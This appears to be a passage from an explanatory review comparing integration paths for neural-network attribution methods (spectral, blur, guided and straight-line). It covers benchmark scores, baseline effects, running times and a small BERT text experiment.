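The spectral path scores best on the first two measures, and Adversarial Gradient Integration scores best on the third. According to the paper's text, the spectral path has the best box overlap on ResNet18 and InceptionV3 and the second best on VGG16, but in the paper's table it ranks second on InceptionV3 and third on VGG16.

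The spectral path's lead over the blur path in the pointing game is also weaker than it looks. The published fractions are consistent with samples of 330, 362 and 360 photographs. If those are the sample sizes, the lead was six photographs on ResNet18, one on VGG16 and 16 on InceptionV3.

The Salient Manipulation Path scored below the straight line in the pointing game on two of the three networks. This weakens the best earlier evidence for the method, which was that it outscored other paths in Zhang and colleagues' pointing game. However, Kim and colleagues ran it with different settings.

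As noted earlier, localization also assumes that the network looks at the object.

### How much of the gap comes from the baseline

Kim and colleagues gave the straight, guided and spectral paths a black baseline. The blur path started from a blurred image, and other methods used adversarial or randomly chosen images, so the main comparison mixes the effect of the path with that of the baseline. A smaller experiment on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18 separates them. It gives DiffID for three paths from three baselines:

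| Baseline | Straight line | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred input | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

The spectral path leads the straight line by 0.189 with a black baseline, but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. With the average colour, it falls slightly behind the guided path. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the spectral path's score varies least between baselines, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which baseline to choose. But replacing the black image with a blurred one gives most of the improvement without changing the path. The straight line from a blurred image scores 0.304, close to the blur path's 0.312 in the main comparison.

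The choice of output matters about as much as the choice of path. Kim and colleagues computed their scores from the class probability. When they used the raw class score instead, the spectral path's DiffID fell by an average of 0.129, slightly more than its average lead over the straight line.

The paths also differed in step count, with most using 200 steps and Adversarial Gradient Integration using up to 15 for each of ten classes. Step count probably matters less for the straight line. In a separate study, Singhi and Kumari found that increasing the straight line's steps from 32 to 128 raised its insertion score on InceptionV3 only from 0.129 to 0.135.

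### Running time

On an NVIDIA B200 graphics processor, the straight line took 1.05 seconds per photograph and the spectral path 1.21 seconds, or 16% longer. Even for a large image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the decomposition takes only about 0.55 seconds. The published code computes the gradients one at a time to save memory, so someone with enough memory could speed up both paths.

The Salient Manipulation Path took about 12 seconds, ten times as long as the spectral path, because it needed 2,040 steps on average. It needs at most 48 under Zhang and colleagues' default ImageNet settings, so the 12 seconds reflects the chosen settings more than the method. Those settings may also have hurt its scores, since Zhang and colleagues found that very short steps worsen its results on both the insertion and deletion tests.

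### Other networks and text

Singhi and Kumari also independently tested the straight, guided and blur paths on ten networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 photographs for each. The blur path had the best insertion score of the three on four networks and the worst on the other six. It scored 0.256 on VGG19 but only 0.039 on VGG16, a very similar network, so part of the variation may come from the set-up. Kim and colleagues, however, found that the blur path did better than the other two on VGG16.

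The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of the paths. Singhi and Kumari found that the guided path had a higher insertion score than the straight line on eight of the ten networks, but did worse on all ten on a measure that relates accuracy to the amount of information in a partly restored image. They also found that the guided path gave visibly different heat maps on a GPU and a CPU. Slightly compressing the photographs changed the guided path's scores the most of the three and the blur path's the least.

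The spectral comparison used three convolutional network designs from 2014 and 2015, which process an image through small sliding filters. Most newer language models and many newer image models are transformers, which let every part of the input draw on every other part. The ranking may not hold for transformers. Henry and colleagues found that the straight line did slightly better than the guided path on a Vision Transformer.

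Kim and colleagues did try transformers in a small experiment on text. They used versions of the language model BERT that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 500 examples in each test. The rows of the grid were words or pieces of words, and the columns were the components of their embeddings. The table gives DiffID:

| Method | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT-base | IMDb, BERT-base | IMDb, BERT-large |
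|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.195 |
| Straight line | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.162 |
| Blur | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| Spectral, ω = 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.155 | 0.171 |
| Spectral, ω = 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.164 |

At the setting used for images, the spectral path does worse than the straight line in three of the four tests. It matches the straight line only when ω is so high that the two paths nearly coincide. On BERT-large, a single gradient multiplied by the input performs better than every path. Kim and colleagues conclude that the strongest patterns in a grid of word embeddings don't generally correspond to the broad meaning of a text, and they present the method as mainly for images.
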